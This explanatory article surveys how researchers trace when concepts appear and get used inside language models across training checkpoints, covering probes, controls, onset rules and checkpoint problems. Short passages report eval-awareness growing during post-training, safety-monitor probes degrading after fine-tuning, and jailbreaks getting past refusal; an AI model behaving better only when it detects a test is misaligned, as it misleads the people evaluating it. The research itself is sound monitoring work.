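# When internal concepts become useful during a language model's training, and whether they can be matched to the final model

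## Concepts, checkpoints and the three questions asked of them

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts in small updates. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. Researchers examine checkpoints to find out when a concept, such as "this text is in French" or "this request should be refused", appears inside the model, when the model starts to rely on it, and whether the concept in an early checkpoint is the same one found in the finished model. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that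 most of the field treats the trained model as static.

### Layers, activations and checkpoints

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads bring in information from other tokens. Its MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) works on one token at a time: it multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both parts add their results to the list and leave the old contents in the sum:

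h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running total h is the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting list plus everything the attention heads and MLP blocks have added so far. An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token, with a few thousand entries in a mid-sized model.

In each training step, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and an algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The models in Pythia, an open family widely used in this area, went through 143,000 such steps. A checkpoint from step 1,000 is a complete, working model that predicts less accurately than the final one. Researchers can give both models the same sentence and compare their activations.

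### Directions, features and dictionaries

In this line of work, a concept is any structure in the activations that a researcher tracks, whether or not it has a human name. The simplest hypothesis is that a model encodes a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that the concept is more strongly present the further an activation lies along that direction. To find a direction for refusal, for example, researchers take the difference between the average activation on prompts the model refuses and the average on prompts it answers. Barez and colleagues consider the general claim that concepts are directions a useful approximation. It holds for some concepts but has known counterexamples.

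Looking at single entries of the list (single neurons) usually works less well, since many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is that models pack more concepts into an activation than it has entries, by letting their directions overlap. Researchers therefore try to unpack activations with a dictionary, a set of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on whose weighted sum approximately rebuilds the activation:

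h ≈ α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + α₃d₃ + …

Each entry of the dictionary is a feature, with its own direction and its own pattern of firing (the texts on which its α is above zero). A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to learn such a dictionary while keeping most of the α's at zero for any one token. Barez and colleagues use the word "feature" only for structures that also affect the model's behaviour, but much dictionary work uses it for any entry and leaves the effect on behaviour to be tested.

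### Measuring a change in the output

Researchers test an effect by changing something inside the model and measuring how much its predictions change. One of the two standard measures is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true next token. Suppose that after "The Colosseum is in" a model gives "Rome", the correct next word, a probability of 0.7, "Italy" 0.2 and "Paris" 0.1. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.7 = 0.36. If a researcher then deletes a direction from the activations and the probabilities become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the cross-entropy rises to −ln 0.5 = 0.69.

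KL divergence compares the whole of the old distribution with the whole of the new one:

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.085

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and is never negative. If the deletion had left "Rome" at 0.7 and swapped the probabilities of "Italy" and "Paris", cross-entropy would have stayed at 0.36, while the KL divergence would have been 0.07. Cross-entropy can even fall after an edit that disturbs the model, if the edit raises the right word's probability. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures. Cross-entropy fell in 8–16% of its interventions on models that fill in hidden words, and in at most about 2% of those on models that predict the next word.

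### Present and used

A concept is present at a checkpoint if a specified kind of probe can read it from the activations better than specified controls can. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from labeled texts and then test on new texts. The controls guard against a probe that has learned the task on its own rather than read the concept from the activations. A concept is used if changing it inside the model changes the model's output.

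It is tempting to infer use from presence, and a network small enough to check by hand shows why this fails. The network has two inner units, a and b. Unit a is 1 if the text is French and 0 otherwise. Unit b is 1 if the text is a question and 0 otherwise. The output is a score for ending the text with a question mark:

score = 0 × a + 1 × b

A probe on unit a reads the language of the text without error, but the network doesn't use this information. The unit's outgoing weight is zero, so setting a to 0 on every text doesn't change the score. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an arithmetic version, a network that adds three digits and has three inner units. One unit holds the sum of the first two digits and another holds the third digit, so a probe reads both quantities perfectly, yet both units have an outgoing weight of zero. The remaining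 unit holds the full sum and produces the answer alone.

Trained networks also contain information they don't use, some of it left over from earlier stages of the computation. The same may be true of brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work in which researchers could decode an object's category from large parts of the human visual system, though only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it. Probes can also do poorly where a network does use the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations of the image patches showing the objects flipped the answer, though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count well from those patches, but swapping their activations no longer affected the answer.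 A weak probe result is therefore poor evidence that a part of the network does nothing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers should treat probes only as a source of hypotheses about use.

### Necessary, sufficient and steerable

The small network could instead be wired so that units a and b are both 1 on French text and 0 otherwise, and the output "continue in French" switches on when a + b reaches 1. On French text, removing either unit alone leaves the output on, because the other still brings the sum to 1. Removing both switches it off. A researcher who removes one unit at a time will see no effect and may conclude that neither unit matters, even though the output depends entirely on the two.

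"Used" can therefore mean three things. A component is necessary if removing it changes the output. A set of components is sufficient if keeping only that set leaves the output nearly unchanged. A concept is steerable if adding its direction to the activations pushes the output towards the concept. The table applies each test to unit a, and adds a version of the network in which a + b must reach 2.

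| Wiring | Probe on a | Remove a | Keep only a | Switch a on in an English text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a has no outgoing weight | perfect | no change | question mark lost | no change at any strength |
| a + b must reach 1 | perfect | no change | no change | output turns French |
| a + b must reach 2 | perfect | French output lost | French output lost | output turns French only if a goes up to 2 |

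The probe column is the same in every row. The removal results do not distinguish an idle unit from a redundant one. The bottom right cell needs careful interpretation because unit a never exceeds 1 on real text, so raising it to 2 produces a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Strong steering can succeed through mechanisms that the unmodified model does not use.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) analyzes the same two gates (OR and AND) using patching, which overwrites activations from one prompt with activations from another. Damaging a working run one component at a time finds both inputs of an AND gate but misses both inputs of an OR gate. Repairing a damaged run one component at a time does the reverse. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) classifies connections by which of these tests finds them. Connections found only by damaging form AND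 gates, those found only by repairing form OR gates, and those found by both have effects that add together.

Redundancy of this kind occurs in real language models. In one example, John and Mary go shopping together, and the prompt stops just before naming the person John hands some milk to. Certain attention heads supply the name "Mary", and when researchers disable one of them, a backup head takes over. The backup usually compensates only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda quote a measurement in which it made up about 0.7 of the lost contribution, so a removal test would detect only the remaining 0.3. Total masking, as in the small network, is the extreme case, and the more common risk is that a removal test measures an effect several times too small.

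Steering can also produce correct answers that a model mostly fails to give by itself. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave Pythia models prompts that pair items with one-word tasks, insert distracting words and then ask for one item's task. At training step 8,000, the version with 1.4 billion parameters (weights) got 298 of 400 questions wrong. Adding a direction that pointed towards the correct answer corrected 239 of these errors, while a random direction of the same length corrected 12. Ravulapalli and Chadha state that such corrections do not show that the unmodified model uses the same direction.

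Even a clean intervention supports a fairly narrow claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. A successful probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, and a successful intervention shows that editing that layer changes refusal on the prompts tested. The intervention does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get round refusals). To explain why a particular prompt got past refusal, the researcher also needs evidence of what the model would have done on that prompt with different activations.

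### The same concept at two checkpoints

Suppose that unit a encodes the language of the text at step 10,000, but by step 100,000 it is 0 on every text and unit b encodes the language instead. A probe trained on a at step 10,000 is useless at step 100,000 because the concept has moved to b, where a new probe can detect it perfectly.

Whether features at two checkpoints count as the same concept depends on the criterion. They might share a direction, fire on the same texts, or have the same effect on the output, and they can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. Barez and colleagues cite cases where the attention heads carrying out an algorithm change during training while the algorithm persists, and others where heads switch from one job to another. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary, a set of directions that reconstructs the activations well, but other sets might do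 so too. Two checkpoints with separate dictionaries may therefore seem to differ only because their dictionaries do. Researchers get around this either by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once (a crosscoder) or by fitting a function that translates one checkpoint's activations into another's (an alignment map). If an alignment map is flexible enough, its success may be partly due to that flexibility, as Bernas and colleagues say of theirs.

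*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) provides direct evidence that concepts move. Duan trained probes for things like harmful requests and personal data on two finished models, froze the probes, and then updated the models. The score was AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after a light form of fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset), compared with 1.9% after quantization, which only stores the weights less precisely. New probes trained on the fine-tuned models recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the information had survived but shifted.

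Other probes transfer better to later checkpoints. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used a probe to predict from activations whether the open model OLMo 3 7B would get a task right. Trained at step 200,000, the probe still scored about 0.75 on the final checkpoint. The paper infers that the link between activations and correctness is a fixed property of the architecture. That seems too strong, because the link could have changed considerably despite a score of 0.75, and many different internal signals could predict whether the model will answer correctly.

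### Why the answers matter

One motive for studying checkpoints is to understand how models learn, because an analysis of only the finished model can mistake what a structure is for or where it came from. Induction heads, for example, are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, so after A B C A B they predict C. Barez and colleagues recount that Olsson and colleagues found these heads forming in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text. Removing the heads from a final model would show only that the final model needs them. Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture so that the heads could form more easily, and the improvement came earlier in training, which is much better evidence that the heads caused it.

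Developers would also like to detect unwanted concepts during training. One current worry is awareness of being tested, because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* is the company's first to describe the use of mechanistic interpretability tools. According to Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic's researchers found that features related to evaluations fired more often as post-training (the stages after the main training on text) went on. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, found that about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the same data roughly doubled how often an open model with 32 billion parameters wrote that it might be under evaluation. This measures the model's output, so it doesn't show when the concept formed inside the model.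 On early warning, Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the demonstrations are retrospective, meaning that researchers first find the structure in the finished model and then trace it back through the checkpoints.

The third motive is maintenance, since a company that uses a probe as a safety monitor will keep updating the model it monitors. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on just 256 examples of refusal behaviour lowered the performance of standard probes by 8.1 points. The company needs to know whether to retrain the monitor, translate it or leave it alone.

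Researchers outside the companies can open only released checkpoints, so the evidence comes mostly from open models of up to about 12 billion parameters, many of them far smaller. Bernas and colleagues studied seven models with 70 million to about a billion parameters. Ravulapalli and Chadha went up to 6.9 billion with Pythia and 13 billion with OLMo-2, another open family. Their results are a reason to be careful about extrapolating from small models to larger ones. At the end of training, probes on the 160- and 410-million-parameter models scored at or barely above the score expected from guessing among the answers in the prompt, while probes on models with 1 billion parameters or more could read the right answer clearly.

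## Choosing checkpoints and fixing in advance what counts as an onset

The onset of a concept is the first checkpoint at which it meets a criterion fixed beforehand, such as a probe scoring above 60%. It depends on which checkpoints the developer saved, which of those the researcher tests, and the criterion itself. Changing any of the three can shift the measured onset by thousands of steps for the same model.

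### The public collections

The research group EleutherAI released the Pythia models in 2023. Each model has 154 checkpoints. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) lists them as the untrained model at step 0, ten checkpoints at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. Twelve of them fall within the first 1,000 steps.

Pythia's main weakness is its age. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, so some concepts may never form in it. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) released Olmicro on 30 November 2026 to bring Pythia's approach to newer models. It has five models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and 1,707 checkpoints, most 1,000 steps apart. Four-fifths of the layers are recurrent. These layers carry a running state from token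 to token and have no ordinary attention heads, so findings about attention heads may not carry over.

Ai2's OLMo family offers larger models and much longer training. *Olmo 3*, from November 2025, has 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions, with checkpoints from every stage of training. Ai2 (2026) added Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that mixes attention with recurrent layers. The step count restarts at each stage, so "step 8,000" could mean three different checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), for example, uses Olmo 3 checkpoints up to step 1,413,814 in the first stage, 47,600 in the second and 11,921 in the third. The later stages can make up a large part of a collection. Ai2 published 267 checkpoints for one 16-layer model, and *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) took half of its sample of 30 from the second stage, where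 it found a clearer signal of change than in general pretraining.

OLMo's early checkpoints are sparser than Pythia's. The first one available for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 comes after 1 billion tokens, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), and ten of Pythia's come earlier than that. According to Ai2's *OLMo* code repository, checkpoints are provided at least every 1,000 steps, but the list for the particular model is worth checking. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, Ai2 later reran the first 37,000 steps to produce a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Ai2's *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training* lists only four steps that appear in both the rerun and the official collection: 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. The rerun started from the same weights but did not reproduce the original exactly, so a researcher who takes early checkpoints from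 the rerun and late ones from the official model is combining two slightly different training runs.

Two other collections are useful because of their training data. BLOOM is multilingual, and *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used it to follow concepts shared between languages. LLM360 includes two 7-billion-parameter models, Amber and Crystal. Amber's data lean towards ordinary language and Crystal's towards code. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) included both models to see how much the data matter.

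### Where to put the checkpoints

Running every test on all 154 checkpoints takes a lot of compute, particularly when a test involves training a dictionary on all of them together. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used 32 Pythia checkpoints: all 20 before step 10,000, four between steps 14,000 and 34,000, and eight between steps 47,000 and 143,000. So 20 of the 32 come from the first 7% of training.

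This makes sense because a lot happens early in training. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied the readout, the matrix that turns a model's last activation into a score for every possible next token. In three Pythia models, the readout reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600, roughly the first 1% of training. Only two public checkpoints, at 512 and 1,000, fall in that range. If 32 checkpoints were evenly spaced, they would be about 4,600 steps apart, and the whole reorganisation would fall between the first two.

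An early event can also be temporary. Dahiya and Blondin tested Pythia models on sentences like the earlier one, in which John hands something to Mary and the model has to supply her name. Early in training, the models start to prefer John, the name that appears twice. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy at choosing between the two names falls to 32% at step 2,000 and later rises to nearly 100%. Checkpoints that skipped from step 512 to step 10,000 would show only improvement.

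How much early detail a study needs depends on its question. Liu and colleagues studied the order in which models learn 91 simple tasks, and sampled checkpoints roughly every 20 billion tokens, or about 9,500 Pythia steps. Their first interval is nearly as long as the entire period that Ge and colleagues covered with 20 checkpoints. This spacing can still separate tasks that models learn far apart in training, such as copying a word and multi-step arithmetic.

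Bayazit and colleagues chose their checkpoints after plotting two measures across training. The first was accuracy on subject–verb agreement (choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject). The second was the cosine similarity of middle-layer activations between every pair of checkpoints, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular). In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, with a smaller bend in the curve at 1 billion, and the activations changed sharply over the same period. The researchers kept the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

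In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the similarity plot shows that the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. Bayazit and colleagues therefore kept checkpoints at 2, 4 and 33 billion tokens and at 3 trillion.

Choosing checkpoints this way is efficient for comparing a model before and after a known jump. It's a poor basis for claims about how suddenly concepts appear in general, because the researcher picked the checkpoints around a jump. Four checkpoints chosen for studying subject–verb agreement may also be unsuitable for studying refusal or French.

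### Converting steps to tokens

Developers use different batch sizes, so comparing models by step can be badly misleading. For Pythia, the model page EleutherAI's *Pythia-2.8B* gives 2,097,152 tokens a step:

tokens seen = step × 2,097,152

Step 1,000 comes after about 2.1 billion tokens, step 8,000 after 16.8 billion, and the final step after 299.9 billion. The open GPT-2 runs in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) process about half a million tokens a step, so their step 8,000 comes after only about 4 billion.

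Published labels round these numbers differently. The "286B" that Bayazit and colleagues give for the end of Pythia's training is 143,000 steps multiplied by exactly 2 million tokens. A reader who divides 286 billion by the true batch size gets step 136,375, and might open the checkpoint at 136,000 instead of the final one. Their "128M" is likewise step 64, by which point the model had trained on 134 million tokens. Ai2's labels for the OLMo 2 rerun give both the step and the token count, as in "step10000-tokens21B". Reporting the step and the exact batch size avoids the problem.

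### What a date on a grid means

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied six Pythia models at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 143,000. If a concept fails the criterion at step 4,000 and meets it at step 8,000, its recorded onset is 8,000. But it could have first met the criterion at any step after 4,000, which is anywhere between 8.4 and 16.8 billion tokens. Testing the public checkpoints at steps 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 would narrow this range to 1,000 steps, the smallest the published checkpoints allow here.

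The gaps on this grid grow with training. The last one runs from 64,000 to 143,000, which is more than half of the run.

Comparing two onsets adds to the uncertainty. If a concept is first found to be present at the 4,000-step checkpoint and first found to be used at the 8,000-step checkpoint, the real delay could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 6,000 steps. If both are first found at the 8,000-step checkpoint, either could have come first, by up to 4,000 steps.

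An onset found at the first checkpoint could have happened at any time before it. Statisticians call such a date left-censored. Xun's probes could already read their target almost perfectly at step 1,000, so their onset can only be dated to "by step 1,000". In one of Ravulapalli and Chadha's analyses, a probe beat its baseline at the first checkpoint. They also compared the onset of the probe's success with the onset of correct answers. They estimated that the two were a factor of 1.15 apart in training time, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.63, so they did not claim a difference in timing.

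The true position of a lowest or highest point can be anywhere between the checkpoints on either side of the observed one. The released 160-million-parameter Pythia has its lowest accuracy on the Mary-and-John task at step 2,000, so the true minimum is between steps 1,000 and 3,000, assuming a single dip. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) retrained the model, saved it every 50 steps through this period, and found the minimum at step 2,850. On the retrained model's page, *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, they call the original spacing too coarse for the dip. Some of the 850-step difference may instead reflect a real difference between the two runs, since their losses at step 1,000 differed by 0.287.

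### Four rules, four dates

Here is an invented series of probe scores on Xun's grid, where guessing would give 0.50:

| Step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Four reasonable rules give four different onsets:

| Rule | Onset | Range allowed by the grid |
|---|---|---|
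| First score above 0.60 | 4,000 | 2,000–4,000 |
| First of three scores in a row above 0.60 | 16,000 | 8,000–16,000 |
| Change point (best split into two flat levels) | 32,000 | 16,000–32,000 |
| Peak | 64,000 | 32,000–143,000 |

The first rule is the simplest and the most likely to give a false onset. Suppose a concept is absent throughout training, and a probe is tested at each checkpoint on 400 examples with an accuracy threshold of 0.55. That threshold is two standard errors above chance, so each checkpoint has about a 2% chance of passing by luck. If the errors at different checkpoints are independent, the chance of at least one false onset is 17% with eight checkpoints and 97% with all 154. Adding checkpoints therefore improves the resolution but makes a false early date more likely.

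Requiring three passes in a row cuts the last figure to about 0.2%, but on a sparse grid it also rules out late onsets. The last possible onset in the invented series is step 32,000, since a later one wouldn't have three checkpoints left. The requirement is also much stricter late in training, where three checkpoints span 111,000 steps, compared with 3,000 at the start.

These two rules can give different onsets on real data. Xun used AUC to measure how well the 12-billion-parameter model's own answer scores separated right answers from wrong ones. From step 2,000 to step 16,000, the values were 0.512, 0.632, 0.561 and 0.662, and they stayed above 0.6 after that. With a threshold of 0.6, the onset is step 4,000 under the first rule and step 16,000 under the second.

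The change-point rule tries every place to cut the series in two, replaces each part by its average, and keeps the cut with the smallest total squared error. In the invented series, the best cut falls between 16,000 and 32,000, with an error of 0.021; the next best has an error of 0.048. The rule needs no threshold, but it produces a date even for a straight line or pure noise, so it needs a test of whether the change is real. He and colleagues built one for the readout. They combined six measures of change into a score that is high only when several kinds of change coincide, then shifted each measure in time independently and recalculated the score. They report the window whose score most exceeded those from the shifted data.

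Ge and colleagues date a feature by the checkpoint where it is strongest. This is sensible for asking when a feature matures, but it would be misleading as an onset, because a feature can be present for most of training before it peaks. The peak in the invented series also depends on the small difference between 0.91 and 0.88.

Thresholds can also be relative, such as half of the model's own best score. Under that rule, a model that ends at 90% on a task would count as having acquired it at 45%, and one that ends at 30% would count at 15%. Liu and colleagues tried both fixed and relative thresholds. With fixed ones, tasks emerged in a similar order across models (an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 is identical order). With relative ones, the consistency disappeared, so their main finding depends on the onset rule. I think the fixed rule better suits their question of when a model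 can do a task, but both results should be reported.

### How a threshold turns smooth growth into a jump

Some measures contain a hidden threshold. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. If only a perfect answer counts, and the tokens are independent, the score is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the score goes from 0.006 to 0.028, 0.107 and 0.349. Per-token accuracy rises by the same amount each time, but the plot of the score stays nearly flat and then climbs steeply, as if the ability had appeared suddenly.

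Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, about abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as models got larger. Many of the jumps disappeared when they used measures that give partial credit. Du and colleagues replied in 2024 that on some tasks performance stays at chance until a model's training loss falls below a certain level, even under continuous measures. Some features inside the model also seem to appear abruptly while others form gradually, according to Ge and colleagues, who track a continuous measure of feature strength.

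A practical safeguard is to plot a continuous measure next to the thresholded one, as Dahiya and Blondin did for the Mary-and-John task. Accuracy measures how often the right name scores higher than the wrong one, while the average difference between the two scores also reflects by how much. The average difference was −0.75 at the low point and +3.79 by the end of training. Both measures reverse, so the dip is not caused by counting only which name scores higher.

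Continuous measures of output can also mislead, because the readout is still learning. He et al. tested the 1-billion-parameter Pythia at step 1,000 on "The keys to the cabinet". The model's own readout ranked "is" above "are", but the final model's readout, applied to the same activation, ranked "are" higher. An onset based on outputs can therefore reflect when the readout learned to express a concept that the activations already contained.

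### Why the rule has to come first

A researcher who chooses a rule after seeing the curves has a lot of freedom over which onset to report. In the invented series, the first-crossing rule puts the onset at step 4,000 and the peak rule puts it at step 64,000. Someone who used the first-crossing rule for presence and the peak rule for use would find a delay of 60,000 steps even if the two curves were identical.

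Xun fixed the models, checkpoints, tasks, thresholds and decision rules before collecting the data meant to decide the question. The protocol ruled out lowering a threshold or changing the grid afterwards, and specified what to conclude if the data were unclear. The data were unclear, and under the rules Xun could not determine whether onset moves with model size or follows a consistent course over training. Xun reported that outcome and claimed no scaling law. The log of these decisions is due for release with the final version of the paper, and until then outsiders can't check that the decisions came before the data.

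A rule also needs to cover concepts that never qualify. Liu and colleagues put all such tasks in a single group at the end of their ordering. Dropping them would have left the slowest tasks out of it.

### Checking that the checkpoints really differ

None of this works if files with different step labels contain the same weights, as some Pythia-2.8B files did. Xun found the problem in 2026 and switched to a version that passed the checks. Ravulapalli and Chadha left Pythia-2.8B out of their Pythia comparison because of the duplicates, and counted only distinct checkpoints for the other sizes.

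Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, traced five generations of uploads. The first two had no noticeable problems. In the third, every checkpoint was a copy of an earlier generation's final model. The fifth, named simply "pythia-2.8b", had two faults. Its single-file versions held the same weights at every step. Its sharded version, which splits the weights over several files, held the checkpoints from the matching steps of the sister model labelled as trained on deduplicated text.

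The first fault would make a concept look fully formed from the start, with no onset. The second is harder to notice because the curves would look normal but describe the wrong model.

The standard check for duplicate checkpoints uses a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and different files almost never do. Hugging Face, the hosting site, lists these hashes, including one for a Pythia-2.8B weight file uploaded by EleutherAI, so a researcher can compare checkpoints before downloading them. Xun required every checkpoint of a model to have a different hash. Without this check, a duplicate is easy to miss because it loads without an error and all checkpoints of one model are about the same size.

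Checking that hashes differ across steps would catch the first fault but miss the second, since the sister model's checkpoints also differ from one another. Catching the second requires also comparing hashes between the two models. Even this can miss a near-copy. In the fourth generation, Li found weights almost identical to the sister model's final checkpoint, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. It helps to test the step-0 model's behaviour as well. The model should predict no better than chance, so if it writes fluent English, the file is mislabelled.

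Li reports that EleutherAI is fixing the files. The fix doesn't correct results from older downloads, so a study of Pythia-2.8B needs to state which upload and which file format it used.

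## Testing whether a concept is present: a probe at every checkpoint

After choosing the checkpoints and the onset rule, a researcher can test whether a concept is present by training a probe on each checkpoint's activations. This is easy and takes little compute, but interpreting a high score is harder.

### From labelled sentences to a curve

Suppose the concept is "this text is in French". The researcher collects 1,000 French and 1,000 English sentences, runs them through a checkpoint and saves the activations at every layer. A logistic probe turns an activation h into a probability:

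P(French) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. Training the probe adjusts w and b to fit the labels but does not change the language model. The probe then classifies sentences that were not in its training data, and the researcher plots its accuracy or AUC against the language model's training step.

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe on each of the 16 layers of 37 early checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, for a total of 592 probes per dataset. All the experiments in the paper took about six hours on one laptop.

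Testing many layers creates the same risk of lucky scores as testing many checkpoints. With 400 test examples and no concept to find, the best of 16 layers scores about 54% if their errors are independent. The researcher therefore has to choose the layer using separate data or decide on it beforehand. Ravulapalli and Chadha dropped one of their older plots because they had used test accuracy to pick the best layer for it.

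### Retraining the probe or freezing it

A researcher can train a new probe at each checkpoint to test whether *any* direction there separates the labels. Another option is to train one probe and apply it unchanged to the other checkpoints, to test whether the same direction separates the labels there too.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested both a frozen probe and retrained probes on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the retrained probes' accuracy fell only to 0.792, so retraining recovered about half of the loss. The other half could be due to information that the model lost or information that became harder for a linear probe to read.

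A frozen probe can also fail simply because a later update shifts all its scores. Suppose it scores French sentences between 2 and 4 and English ones between −4 and −2, with the cut-off at 0. If an update lowers every score by 5, all the French sentences fall below the cut-off and accuracy drops to 50%. But every French sentence still scores higher than every English one, so AUC stays at 1. AUC is therefore the safer measure for frozen probes.

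Finding when a concept becomes present requires training a new probe at each checkpoint. A probe trained on the final model and applied to earlier checkpoints instead measures when the concept settled into its final direction.

### What the controls rule out

| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random label per word | Gives each word a random label and trains a second probe to predict it | The probe memorises words |
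| Shuffled labels | Shuffles the real labels among the examples | The procedure beats chance even on meaningless labels |
| Untrained network | Trains the probe on the step-0 checkpoint | The concept was readable before training |
| Bag of words | Trains a classifier on word counts, without the model | The words alone give the label away |
| Held-out construction | Trains on some sentence types and tests on another | The probe relies on cues peculiar to its training sentences |

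*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the random-label control. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each word was randomly assigned one of the 45 labels and kept it in every sentence. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

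A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. This second probe could memorise nearly as well as it could read parts of speech, so its high score is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the control task because its best possible solution is a lookup table, which makes it unlike a real language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy drops substantially when the probe reads a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily the activations reveal which word is present.

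The control often has little effect on the date assigned to a concept. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) measured selectivity for 12 concepts at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. The control scores hardly changed during training, so for many concepts subtracting them only shifted the curve down. A rule based on the steepest rise therefore gives nearly the same date with or without the subtraction. But a rule that requires positive selectivity can fail to date a concept at all. For two grammatical concepts, selectivity rose steadily but was negative at every checkpoint, because a word's identity was easier to read than its place in the sentence structure.

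Shuffled labels mainly catch mistakes in the procedure, such as test examples leaking into the training set. He and colleagues found that probes trained on shuffled labels stayed below 0.56 on the tasks in the next table, where guessing gives 0.50.

The untrained network is a much more demanding control, and the step-0 checkpoint provides it for free. These are accuracies for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia from He and colleagues:

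| Task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, final model | Model's own answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural subject | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Which of two people receives an object | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Which of two numbers is greater | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

A model with random weights still preserves information about its input, so a probe can learn to tell one token from another. In the number task, it can learn that the token "84" usually belongs to the greater number. This shortcut can also work on the test set, which shared individual numbers with the training set but no pairs. The perfect final score is therefore poor evidence that the model compares the numbers, and He and colleagues do not claim that it does. Of these three tasks, only the first lets the probe benefit much from the model's training.

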